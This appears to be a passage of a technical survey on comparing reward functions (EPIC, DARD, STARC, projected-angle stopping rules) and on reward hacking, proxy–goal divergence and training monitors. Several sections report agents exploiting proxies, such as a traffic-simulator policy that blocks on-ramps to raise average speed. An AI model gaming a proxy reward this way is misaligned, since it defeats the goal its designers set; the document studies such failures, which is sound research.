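Wulfe and colleagues propose an alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It draws the next states in the canonical step from a model of the environment, so it evaluates rewards mostly on realistic transitions. DARD gave the fitted model a distance of 0.028 in the first task and ranked the two learned rewards correctly in the second. But it needs an accurate model of the environment, and the environment must not change much. It also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as they do for a robot that moves in very short time steps, because small errors in the reward model then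 dominate the comparison. Unlike EPIC, DARD was introduced without a regret bound.

A related difficulty is that we cannot calculate the averages in the canonical step properly if we know the rewards only for transitions in a fixed record of behaviour. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonical form to make it less sensitive to missing transitions. In their experiments, which ranged from grids to the game StarCraft II, the resulting distance was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising when two rewards came from the same agent.

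### Later uses

EPIC has become a common way to check learned rewards when the true reward is available. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, used it on models that assign rewards from images and text, and found smaller distances after fine-tuning in every environment. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) used a shortcut that applies when rewards depend only on the current state. In that case M(*s*) is R(*s*), so the canonical form reduces to γ(R(*s*′) − M̄), and EPIC becomes the plain Pearson distance between the two sets of rewards.

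Other researchers have used EPIC in training. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) minimised the distance to match skills that a program had already learned to new tasks, and *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) used it as a penalty while inferring rewards from demonstrations. This requires more care than using EPIC as a check, because the distance becomes a proxy once it is minimised, and minimising it does little to correct errors on transitions with little weight.

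The largest recent test gives a less encouraging result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot policy on it and revises it based on the result. It measures the distance between the best reward from each round and the task's official reward, which the language model never saw. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. So the written rewards had much in common with the official ones, but the distance did not predict which of them would work. Ranking the benchmark scores within each task and then pooling the tasks gives a rank correlation between distance and score of −0.08 for the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 for four tasks in which simulated bodies move, although it reached 0.4 in one direction or the other on individual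 tasks. Over five rounds of revision, the distance from the official reward fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

One possible reason is that the score after limited training depends on how easily a program can learn from a reward, as well as on which behaviour the reward scores highest. EPIC is designed to ignore shaping, which designers use to make learning easier. The coverage distribution may also have contributed. It consisted of transitions from a policy that was already competent at the task, much like the expert behaviour under which Mirage looked perfect.

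## STARC: distances that bound regret from both sides

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), introduced by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that compare two reward functions within one environment, whereas EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in that environment.

Three kinds of change preserve this ranking, and EPIC removes two of them, positive rescaling and potential shaping. It doesn't remove the third, redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not their average. Suppose a walk is equally likely to end in sun or rain. A reward of 2 for sunny walks and 0 for rainy ones is then equivalent to a reward of 1 for every walk, because the walker can't choose the weather and gets 1 on average either way. Changing the reward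 for a transition that never happens is also redistribution, since that transition doesn't affect the average.

### The three steps

The first step, canonicalising, replaces each reward function with a standard form shared by all versions that differ only by shaping and redistribution. The practical method that Skalse and colleagues suggest is called value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It takes any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and works out *v*(*s*), the average discounted reward that the policy earns from state *s* onwards. The canonical form is:

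C(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = E[R(*s*, *a*, S′) + γ*v*(S′)] − *v*(*s*)

The next state S′ follows the environment's probabilities, so redistributing rewards across next states has no effect if their average stays the same. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers *v*(*s*) by Φ(*s*), which cancels the terms that shaping added to R. The result is the advantage of taking action *a* once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following it from the start.

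The second step removes the effect of rescaling by dividing the canonical form by its norm, a measure of its size. Common choices are the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) and the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value). If the canonical form is zero everywhere, it stays as it is. The third step measures the distance between the two normalised forms, again with a norm of the user's choice.

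In the walking example, γ is ½. Under the true reward, the random policy has value 2 from the rested state and 0 from the tired state. Under the proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every walk, the random policy has value 1 from both states.

| State and action | True reward | Canonical form | Divided by its L2 norm | Proxy | Canonical form of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, walk | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
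| Rested, stay in | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tired, walk | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tired, stay in | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The proxy's canonical form already has a norm of 1. The normalised columns differ by 0, 0, −1 and 1, which gives an L2 distance of 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 2. Halving it gives 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Figures below use the halved distance unless stated otherwise.

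EPIC also gave 0.71, because someone who acts at random in this example is equally likely to be rested or tired the next day, as EPIC assumes. The two methods disagree about the proxy that differs from the true reward only by giving −5 for walking and being rested afterwards, which is impossible. EPIC gave it a distance of 0.41. Its STARC distance is 0, which is right because the proxy matches the true reward on every possible transition.

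However, the result holds only for one environment. The proxy that gives 1 for walking when rested and 0 otherwise is at a distance of 0.23 from the true reward, or 0.27 if staying in doesn't cure tiredness. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, since VAL needs only sampled transitions, which can come from the environment where the reward will be used. That works if the environment is available in advance.

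### Soundness and completeness

Suppose the proxy U scores policy π′ at least as high as policy π, so that an optimiser might switch from π to π′. The switch may lower the true value. A distance *d* is sound if there is a constant *b* such that, for every switch of this kind:

J_V(π) − J_V(π′) ≤ *b* × (max J_V − min J_V) × *d*

It is complete if there is a positive constant *a* such that, for at least one such switch:

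J_V(π) − J_V(π′) ≥ *a* × (max J_V − min J_V) × *d*

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss, and completeness means that a large distance implies that some switch of policy is harmful. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two reward functions that each give all policies the same value. The constants in these bounds may depend on the environment and on the version of the distance, but not on the two reward functions.

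The guarantee covers all pairs of policies, so it applies to half-trained policies as well as optimal ones. The next table compares the distance with the largest loss from a single policy switch and the regret from full optimisation, both as shares of the goal's range.

| Proxy reward for walking when rested, when tired | STARC distance | Worst-case loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0 |
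| 5, −4 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1, −100 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| −3, 1 (the goal reversed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first proxy and the reversed goal are both hackable, but the distance clearly distinguishes them. In this small example, the worst-case loss is always between 0.9 and 2.2 times the distance.

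One member of the family makes the proof of soundness short. Rescale both reward functions so that the values of all policies span a range of exactly 1, and write D(π) for J_V(π) − J_U(π). Then:

J_V(π) − J_V(π′) = D(π) − D(π′) + [J_U(π) − J_U(π′)]

The bracket is never positive, because the proxy scores π′ at least as high as π. The rest is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of D. If we use that difference as the distance, the loss cannot exceed it, so *b* is 1. Skalse and colleagues extend soundness to the other members using the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, any two norms differ by at most a constant factor.

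The proof of completeness, like the proof that almost every proxy is hackable, takes a small step within the set of occupancy measures. This step leaves the proxy's value unchanged but lowers the true value, and the further apart the two reward functions are, the more true value it can lose. (The distance is in effect a measure of the angle between them, which the next section uses to decide when to stop optimising.)

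### Why EPIC's regret bound is not enough

EPIC also has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. But the bound is proportional to the size of the true reward function, and much of that size may come from rewards that no policy can influence.

For example, suppose each day is dry or wet with equal probability, regardless of what the agent does. The true reward gives 1 for every walk, plus 10 if the next day is dry and minus 10 if it is wet. The proxy has the same weather terms but subtracts 1 for every walk. It therefore ranks all policies in exactly the reverse order, and optimising it produces the worst possible policy under the true reward. Yet with equal weights on all transitions, the EPIC distance is only 0.05, because the weather terms account for most of the variation in both canonical forms and give them a correlation of 0.995.

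If we raise the weather payments to 1,000, the EPIC distance falls to 0.0005, while the size of the true reward grows a hundredfold. Their product stays at about 0.5, so EPIC's bound still holds but gets no tighter. No constant *b* can make EPIC sound, because the distance can be as small as we like while the loss remains total. VAL averages the weather payments away, and the STARC distance is 1.

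Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with the range of values that policies can reach, not with the size of the reward function. That is clearly right in this example, because the weather payments do not make a wrong decision about walking any less serious.

EPIC is not complete either. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for a walk on a dry day if the next day is also dry, 0.1 if the next day is wet, and 0 for everything else. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Whatever the chance of rain, both rank policies the same way, by how often they result in a walk on a dry day, but EPIC still assigns the two functions a positive distance.

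### DARD as a halfway solution

DARD, the distance that Wulfe and colleagues proposed as an improvement on EPIC, also uses the environment's dynamics. Its canonical form is:

C(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γR(*s*′, A, S″) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow *s*, and S″ is a state that can follow *s*′. The last term is a problem because it pairs S′ with S″, which may not be reachable from S′. For example, suppose the left road from a fork leads to a village and then a lake, and the right road leads to a farm and then a forest. For the step from the fork to the village, the last term can include a jump from the farm to the lake. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found that learned reward functions were not very sensitive to these small departures from reality.

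Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD's canonical form might not rank policies the same way as the original reward, because its last term depends on *s* and *s*′ together, which no potential shaping can do. They add that applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once, and that DARD does not remove redistribution.

They also construct a case where DARD is not complete. Three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two reward functions differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive. The counterexample requires a coverage distribution that includes the impossible transitions, so it is less damaging than it looks. Both canonical forms are zero on every possible transition.

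DARD has a practical advantage over EPIC when data is missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the methods on a constant reward with random shaping, using potentials of up to 20 in size. The canonical form should be the same whatever the shaping. But when about 77% of the transitions were missing, EPIC's result for one transition had a standard deviation of 7.36, while DARD's varied less.

### The 2023 experiments

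Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions from random environments with 32 states and four actions. Most of the measures combined one of six canonicalisation options, one of which was to skip that step, with different norms for the other two steps. For each pair, they found the best policy for each reward function, measured how much it lost under the other as a share of the available range, and averaged the two losses. They calculated how well each measure correlated with this regret.

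| Canonical form | Norm for scaling | Norm for distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L2 | L2 | 0.618 |
| EPIC | L2 | L2 | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 | L2 | 0.782 |
| VAL | L2 | L2 | 0.856 |
| DARD | L1 | L1, weighted | 0.861 |
| VAL | L1 | L1 | 0.873 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | L1 | L1, weighted | 0.876 |

The weighted norms count each transition in proportion to its probability. VAL did better than the EPIC form with 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, but the choice of norm mattered about as much as the canonical form. Changing only the norms raised DARD from 0.782 to 0.861, above the L2 version of VAL, and one combination reduced EPIC to 0.052. The highest-scoring measure is not a STARC distance, because it doesn't remove redistribution. Its weighted norm may have had an effect similar to removing redistribution by ignoring impossible transitions.

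The set-up also favoured methods that use the dynamics. Every combination of state, action and next state had its own random reward, but each action could realistically lead to only about five of the 32 states on average. Most of the rewards that EPIC took into account were therefore irrelevant noise. Learned reward models can give similarly arbitrary rewards to transitions outside their training data, but a hand-written reward that depends only on the current state does not.

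A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves its fingertip to a target. Its state is 11 continuous numbers, so the researchers had to train a neural network to estimate *v* and take random samples to estimate the norms. Distances in this experiment are not halved, so they run from 0 to 2.

| Reward function compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
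| The true reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The true reward multiplied by −1 | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so all noise adds to the distance, and they note that it can still be used for ranking. However, a regret bound needs the actual distance, and a user who measured 0.90 couldn't tell that the reward was perfect.

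Estimating *v* also makes STARC slower. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that the calculation is iterative and can take about as much work as learning a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. The objection is strongest in large environments. Still, evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, and the result does not depend on a successful search for a good policy.

### Is this a complete answer?

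Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions. They argue that any two sound and complete distances must agree up to constant factors. If *d*₁ is complete with constant *a* and *d*₂ is sound with constant *b*, then the worst-case loss, as a share of the range, is at least *a* × *d*₁ and at most *b* × *d*₂, so *d*₁ is at most *b*/*a* times *d*₂. Swapping the roles of the two distances gives a bound in the other direction.

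If two distances are within constant factors of each other, one goes to zero whenever the other does, but they can still rank two proxies differently. Suppose the normalised rewards of one proxy differ from the goal's by 0.6 on each of two transitions, and those of another differ by 0 and 1. The second proxy is closer by the sum of the differences (1 against 1.2), but the first is closer by the largest difference (0.6 against 1). With 32 states and four actions, there are 4,096 combinations of state, action and next state, so the sum can be up to 4,096 times the largest difference.

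Such a reversal occurs in the walking example too. By the L2 distance, the proxy with rewards 5 and −4 is closer to the goal than the one with rewards 1 and 0 (0.18 against 0.23). By the distance from the short soundness proof, which is based on the range of policy values, it is farther away (0.35 against 0.25). Both are STARC distances. For these two proxies, the range-based distance matches the worst-case losses exactly, while the L2 distance ranks them in the wrong order.

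The constants can also be very large. Suppose someone can go to any of a million places each day, half worth 1 and half worth 0. The proxy matches these values except at one worthless place, which it scores at 2. An optimiser of the proxy goes there every day and loses all the available value. Yet the L2 distance is only 0.002, the same as for the first proxy in the walking example, whose worst-case loss was 0.25%. Soundness still holds, but with a *b* of at least 500. The problem is again low-weight states, since one place in a million hardly affects an L2 norm.

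In this example the distance is about 2/√N for N places, so *b* has to grow with N, and with infinitely many places no *b* is large enough. The proofs rely on all norms being equivalent up to constant factors, which is true only in finitely many dimensions. For example, a difference of 1/N on each of N transitions has a sum of 1 but a maximum of 1/N, so no fixed factor relates the sum to the maximum as N grows. One can still compute a STARC distance in a continuous environment such as Reacher, but the theorems no longer apply. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have extended the full set of theorems to continuous states.

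The short soundness proof partly solves this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of states. As long as the ranges are finite, the distance based on policy values bounds the loss with a *b* of 1. For the million places, this distance is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, a clear warning. But computing it requires the training that direct comparison was supposed to replace, because it involves finding the best and worst policies for each reward function and for the difference between the two rescaled functions.

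Completeness also depends on a strict definition of loss. In the walking example, the proxies that pay 3 and 1 and those that pay 1 and −100 are both at a distance of 0.47 from the goal. Fully optimising the first can lose half the range, while fully optimising the second loses nothing, because its best policy is also the best for the goal. The second proxy's distance is large because it ranks staying in for ever above some nearly perfect policies that occasionally include a walk when tired. That ranking matters if training may stop early or the environment restricts the choice of policies, but someone who can find the true optimum would be wrong to reject the proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive distances.

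### Learning goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. It has to assume how the agent turns preferences into actions, for example that the agent always acts optimally, or that it chooses better actions with higher probability. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how far the learned reward can be from the true one if this assumption is slightly wrong. It measures that distance with the halved L2 version of STARC, using the smallest-norm canonical form.

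For a wide class of methods, if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the agent's real one, it is impossible to guarantee a distance of less than 0.5. The same is true for errors in the assumed transition probabilities. (Unrelated reward functions are at about 0.71.)

The walking example shows how a small error can have such a large effect. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 can't tell whether the reward includes shaping with a potential of 100 for being tired, because at 0.5 this shaping doesn't change behaviour. If the real discount factor is 0.6, the shaping terms no longer cancel completely, leaving a penalty of 10 for every walk. The best policy is then never to walk, and the VAL version of the distance from the true reward is 0.60. If the real factor is 0.501, a potential of 10,000 leaves the same penalty.

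A learner that favours small or simple reward functions would be unlikely to choose a potential of 10,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but this helps only if the true reward is in the restricted set.

They also show that if the assumed behaviour changes continuously with the reward, even small errors in the observed behaviour make it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is closer to the true one than the maximum distance of 1. Two people with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny error in observing one of them can reverse the inferred reward. This result depends heavily on the choice of distance, because STARC ignores the strength of preferences. Optimising the reversed reward would cause someone with such weak preferences very little loss in their own terms.

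Skalse and Abate describe STARC as quite strong and suggest that other distances might allow weaker guarantees. Their results concern the worst case over a large set of reward functions, so they do not show that typical errors are this large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites an empirical study in which wrong assumptions about behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate assumptions reduced them.

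## Using the angle between goal and proxy to decide when to stop

If we know roughly how far a proxy is from the goal, we can decide how long to optimise it. Karwowski and colleagues (ICLR 2024) measure this distance as an angle. They use it to explain why performance on the true goal often rises and then falls during training, and to work out when to stop before a fall can begin.

### The projected angle

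With finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, so we can picture it as an arrow. Occupancy measures are points in the same space, and together they form a solid with flat faces (in the walking example, a triangle). On each face, some action has frequency zero.

Karwowski and colleagues project the goal and proxy reward vectors onto the directions in which policies can differ. This removes exactly the part of each reward that is potential shaping. The projected angle θ is the angle between the two resulting vectors.

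An angle of 0° means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 180° means they rank them in reverse. Half the L2 distance between the projected arrows, once both are scaled to length 1, is a STARC distance and equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the projected angle. In the walking example, the proxy that gives 1 for every walk is at 90° to the true reward, and the proxy that rewards only walking when rested is at 24°.

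### Why the goal rises and then falls

Suppose training starts from a policy that gives every action some chance of being taken, so its point lies inside the solid. Suppose also that training uses steepest ascent, always moving in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. Until the point reaches the solid's boundary, it moves in the direction of the proxy's arrow. Each unit of movement changes the true value by cos θ times the length of the goal's arrow, so the true value rises whenever θ is below 90°.

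Eventually the point reaches a face, where the frequency of some action is zero and can't go lower. The proxy can usually still rise, but only if the point moves along the face. The new direction is the proxy's arrow projected onto that face, and it may lead away from the goal even though the original arrow didn't.

Let φ be the angle between the proxy's arrow and a line pointing straight out of the face. If φ is small, training hits the face almost head-on, and sliding along it raises the proxy only slightly. The goal can fall only if θ, the angle between the goal and the proxy, is larger than φ, so a proxy with a small θ is safer.

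Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along the path. Suppose one stretch were steeper than the one before it. A straight line from the start of the first stretch to the end of the second would then be steeper than the first stretch. Because the solid has no dents, that line would stay inside it, and steepest ascent would have taken it instead. Training therefore runs into faces more and more directly, and the risk of a fall in the goal grows with optimisation pressure.

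### An example with two states and two actions

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is equally likely to start in either of two states and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows their reward functions and one reading of their diagram of the environment. The near proxy is the average of the true reward and the far proxy.

| State and action | Chance that the next state is 0 | True reward | Near proxy | Far proxy |
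|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, action A | 90% | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| State 0, action B | 10% | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| State 1, action A | 50% | 0.538 | 0.467 | 0.396 |
| State 1, action B | 80% | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

The best policy for the true reward is to take action B in state 0, which usually leads to state 1, and action A in state 1. Its value is 4.24. If training starts from random behaviour and follows steepest ascent, the results are:

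| | Near proxy | Far proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the goal, θ | 15.2° | 38.8° |
| Angle at the first face, φ | 15.8° | 7.8° |
| True value at the start | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| True value on reaching the face | 3.61 | 3.36 |
| True value at the end | 4.24 | 2.51 |

With either proxy, the agent first gives up action B in state 1, which brings it to a face. The near proxy then favours action B in state 0, and training ends at the best policy. The far proxy favours action A there, so the agent spends most of its time in state 0 and loses nearly all the true value it had gained. (The paper's text gives the near proxy the larger angle, which must be a slip.)

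### How often the goal falls

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in four kinds of small environment:

- grids of up to 14 × 14 cells
- grids with a cliff, where a move beside the edge has a 50% chance of ending in a fall
- random environments with up to 512 states
- branching trees of choices

In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true goal, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They also varied the discount factor and the share of rewards that were zero. They then optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, using two methods. One uses the shrinking bonus for random behaviour. The other makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its long-run value, and more steeply as the pressure rises.

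In 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points, the true value was lower at full pressure than at some weaker pressure. This figure counts every such fall, however small. In follow-up experiments on random environments, falls were larger for proxies at larger angles, but the average fall at 90°, estimated from a fitted line and counting runs with no fall, was only about 3% of the goal's range. The true value also tended to peak earlier when the angle was larger. The number of states made no significant difference.

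The 19.3% also depends on how the researchers chose the rewards. A commenter on their summary of the paper calls random selection "an extremely dubious assumption", because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart. Blending the two rewards also gives smaller angles, but a real designer's errors are not random blends. The experiment shows that falls happen in many environments, but not how often they happen with real proxies.

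### The stopping rule

Suppose we know only the proxy and an upper bound θ on its angle from the goal. Let α be the angle between the proxy's arrow and the current direction of training. The angle between the goal's arrow and that direction could then be as large as α + θ. No goal within the bound can fall while α + θ is at most 90°, but at least one does once the sum exceeds 90°.

We can check this condition without knowing the goal. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is cos α times the length of its projected arrow, and α + θ > 90° is the same condition as cos α < sin θ. So training should stop before the first step for which:

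proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected proxy

The distance moved is the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, so a program that followed it literally would normally stop at once.)

In the example, the far proxy's arrow has length 0.228 and sin θ is 0.63, so the threshold is 0.143. The proxy gains 0.228 per unit of movement up to the face and 0.031 after it, which is below the threshold. Training therefore stops at the face, with a true value of 3.36 instead of 2.51. For the near proxy, the threshold is 0.072 and the gain along the face is 0.075, so training continues to the best policy.

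Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those along a single path. The objective is the proxy's value minus a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy's arrow. The penalty is proportional to tan θ, so it grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. They tested only the stopping rule in their experiments, not this objective.

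### What stopping early costs

The rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it often stopped training while the true reward was still rising. The table shows how much true reward was lost compared with optimising the proxy fully, for the method with the shrinking bonus. Average losses under the other method were within about two percentage points of these.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain |
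|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

The losses are high because the rule protects every goal within the bound. When training reaches a face, continuing may lower a few of these goals but would still raise most of them, usually including the real goal. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

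In runs where a fall would have occurred, stopping lost more on average than it saved if the fall was smaller than about 21% of the goal's range. This break-even point comes from a fitted line, and the relationship between the size of the fall and the loss from stopping is loose. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the loss, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. If both projected arrows have length 1, the loss is at most the diameter of the solid minus the distance travelled times cos θ. This limit can be very loose. For the far proxy in the example, the actual loss is 0.88, but the limit is 3.05 on the original scale, which is more than the whole range of the goal (2.83).

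A commenter predicted that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. Suppose the proxy in the video game Mario rewards moving right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a goal that rewards falling into pits would initially rise with the proxy. To protect that goal, training would have to stop before Mario learned to jump over the first pit. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle rules out goals this opposed to the proxy. That is right if the bound is tight enough, and the experiments suggest that stopping early loses a substantial part of the possible improvement, but not all of it.

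The rule can also leave the agent acting partly at random, because it may stop training before most actions have been ruled out. With the far proxy in the example, the final policy takes action A in state 0 only 69% of the time. Another commenter points out that such a policy may be unpredictable and do badly in individual runs even if it does well on average.

### Who supplies the bound?

The experiments could use the correct angle because the researchers had written both reward functions. In practice someone has to supply a bound on the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is too small. With a bound of 5° for the far proxy, training would not stop at the face and the true value would fall to 2.51, just as it does without the rule. A bound that is too large can stop training too early. With a bound of 20° for the near proxy, training would stop at 3.61, before reaching 4.24.

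Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The first approach looks difficult because Skalse and Abate showed that when the discount factor is slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 (an angle of 60°) can be guaranteed. With a bound of 60°, training would have to stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement dropped by more than about 13%.

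The rule is more promising as a way to decide when to collect more information. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that pauses training whenever the rule would stop it, so that someone can provide a better proxy with a smaller bound. They prove that the algorithm eventually reaches the best policy for the true goal if the bounds shrink to zero. People don't have to measure the goal precisely until training requires it, but the algorithm still assumes that they can measure it as precisely as they like.

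### The dispute over uniform weights

The projected angle gives every combination of state and action equal weight. Commenters questioned this choice when Karwowski and colleagues posted their summary on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety and rationality. John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere can do little harm, but in the standard examples the proxy breaks down completely in some new situation. When the British paid for dead snakes to reduce the snake population, people began to farm snakes. Wentworth worried that a bound on the angle assumes the proxy is a good approximation, an assumption that fails in such cases.

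Another commenter suggested that the problem was how states were weighted. Two reward functions could have a small angle between them because they agree on a vast number of improbable states, while disagreeing on the few that matter. The commenter proposed weighting states by how likely they are to occur in future.

Oliver Hayman, a co-author of the paper, agreed that uniform weights are probably far from any behaviour seen in practice. But Hayman argued that in many cases of Goodhart's law, the reward functions only seem close because people compare them on a particular kind of behaviour, such as honest snake-catching, and that they are already far apart under uniform weights. Hayman said that uniform weights follow naturally from the mathematics and capture something about generalisation, because they require agreement across most states and actions.

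A small calculation supports both sides. Suppose that each day someone can catch one wild snake, breed two snakes or do nothing. The goal is the number of wild snakes killed, and the proxy is the number of dead snakes handed in. The projected angle between goal and proxy is 90°, which is a clear warning against optimising the proxy. But records from before anyone bred snakes would show the two in perfect agreement.

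But the angle depends on how finely we divide up the options, which is a general problem with uniform weights. If we list 100 places to catch a snake and 100 ways of doing nothing, but keep breeding as a single option, the angle drops to 16°, even though fully optimising the proxy still leads to breeding snakes every day.

The stopping rule still works in this version if we give it the correct angle. Training starts from a random choice among the 201 options and first drops the option of doing nothing. The rule then stops training, with 98% of days spent catching wild snakes. The rule would fail if the bound on the angle were below about 8°, and someone who estimated the angle from the old records would choose such a bound. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest as a criticism of how people would obtain the bound. The theorem holds as long as the bound is correct, however badly the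 proxy fails in new situations.

### Monitoring and milder optimisation

Some later work tracks the true reward directly. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on language models for legal reasoning, defines two monitors, one of which is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent window of training. The paper treats a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards zero as a warning. However, in the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the correlation among the top scorers went to zero while the goal kept rising, so a low correlation does not prove that optimisation is doing harm.

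The other monitor is the proxy's gain minus a multiple of the true reward's gain. The multiple comes from the first tenth of training, when the two are assumed to move together. If the true reward fell steadily from the start as the proxy rose, the multiple would be negative and the monitor would stay at zero. Both monitors need regular measurements of the true reward, and anyone who has those can check directly whether it is falling, without a bound on the angle.

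The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes applying the usual KL penalty to language models and then checking them against fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The penalty discourages large changes in any direction, whereas the angle rule allows them as long as they would improve the outcome under every goal within the bound. Both rely on assumptions about the proxy's errors, since the angle rule needs a correct bound and Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

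No one seems to have published a test of the angle rule on a language model. One commenter on LessWrong doubts that training such a model resembles steepest ascent through occupancy measures. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the guarantee would still hold if it doesn't, although training might stop at a worse point than necessary. More fundamentally, the rule needs the distance between successive occupancy measures. Anyone using it in a large environment has to estimate that distance from sampled behaviour, which they acknowledge may be resource-intensive and noisy.

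## Closeness measured on behaviour already seen

People usually compare a proxy with the goal on recorded behaviour, such as the routes drivers take now or the answers a language model gives before further training. They score a sample of this behaviour with both measures and check how well the scores agree. The data are easy to get, but optimising the proxy then changes the behaviour.

### Correlation under a reference policy

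Laidlaw and colleagues base a definition of reward hacking on this practice. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

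One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. A program trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so the cars already on the motorway drove fast while the others waited indefinitely.

Whether a proxy is hackable in this sense depends on the base policy. In the walking example, one proxy gives 1 for every walk. If the base policy is to always walk when rested and to rest on 99% of tired days, the correlation is 0.99, but optimising the proxy leads to always walking, which cuts the true value from 3.99 to 2. If the base policy is to toss a coin every day, the correlation is only 0.63, but always walking is as good as the base policy, so no hacking occurs. The definition measures harm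 relative to the base policy, and a high correlation can mean that the base policy was already good and varied little.

### The chi-squared bound

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward of any new policy. Let G_U and G_V be the new policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If *r* is the correlation, then:

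G_V ≥ (G_U − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

The last term contains the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, μ for the new policy and μ₀ for the base policy, both scaled to add up to 1:

χ² = Σ (μ(*s*, *a*) − μ₀(*s*, *a*))² / μ₀(*s*, *a*)

This is zero if the two policies behave identically. It is infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never does, and then the bound is uninformative.

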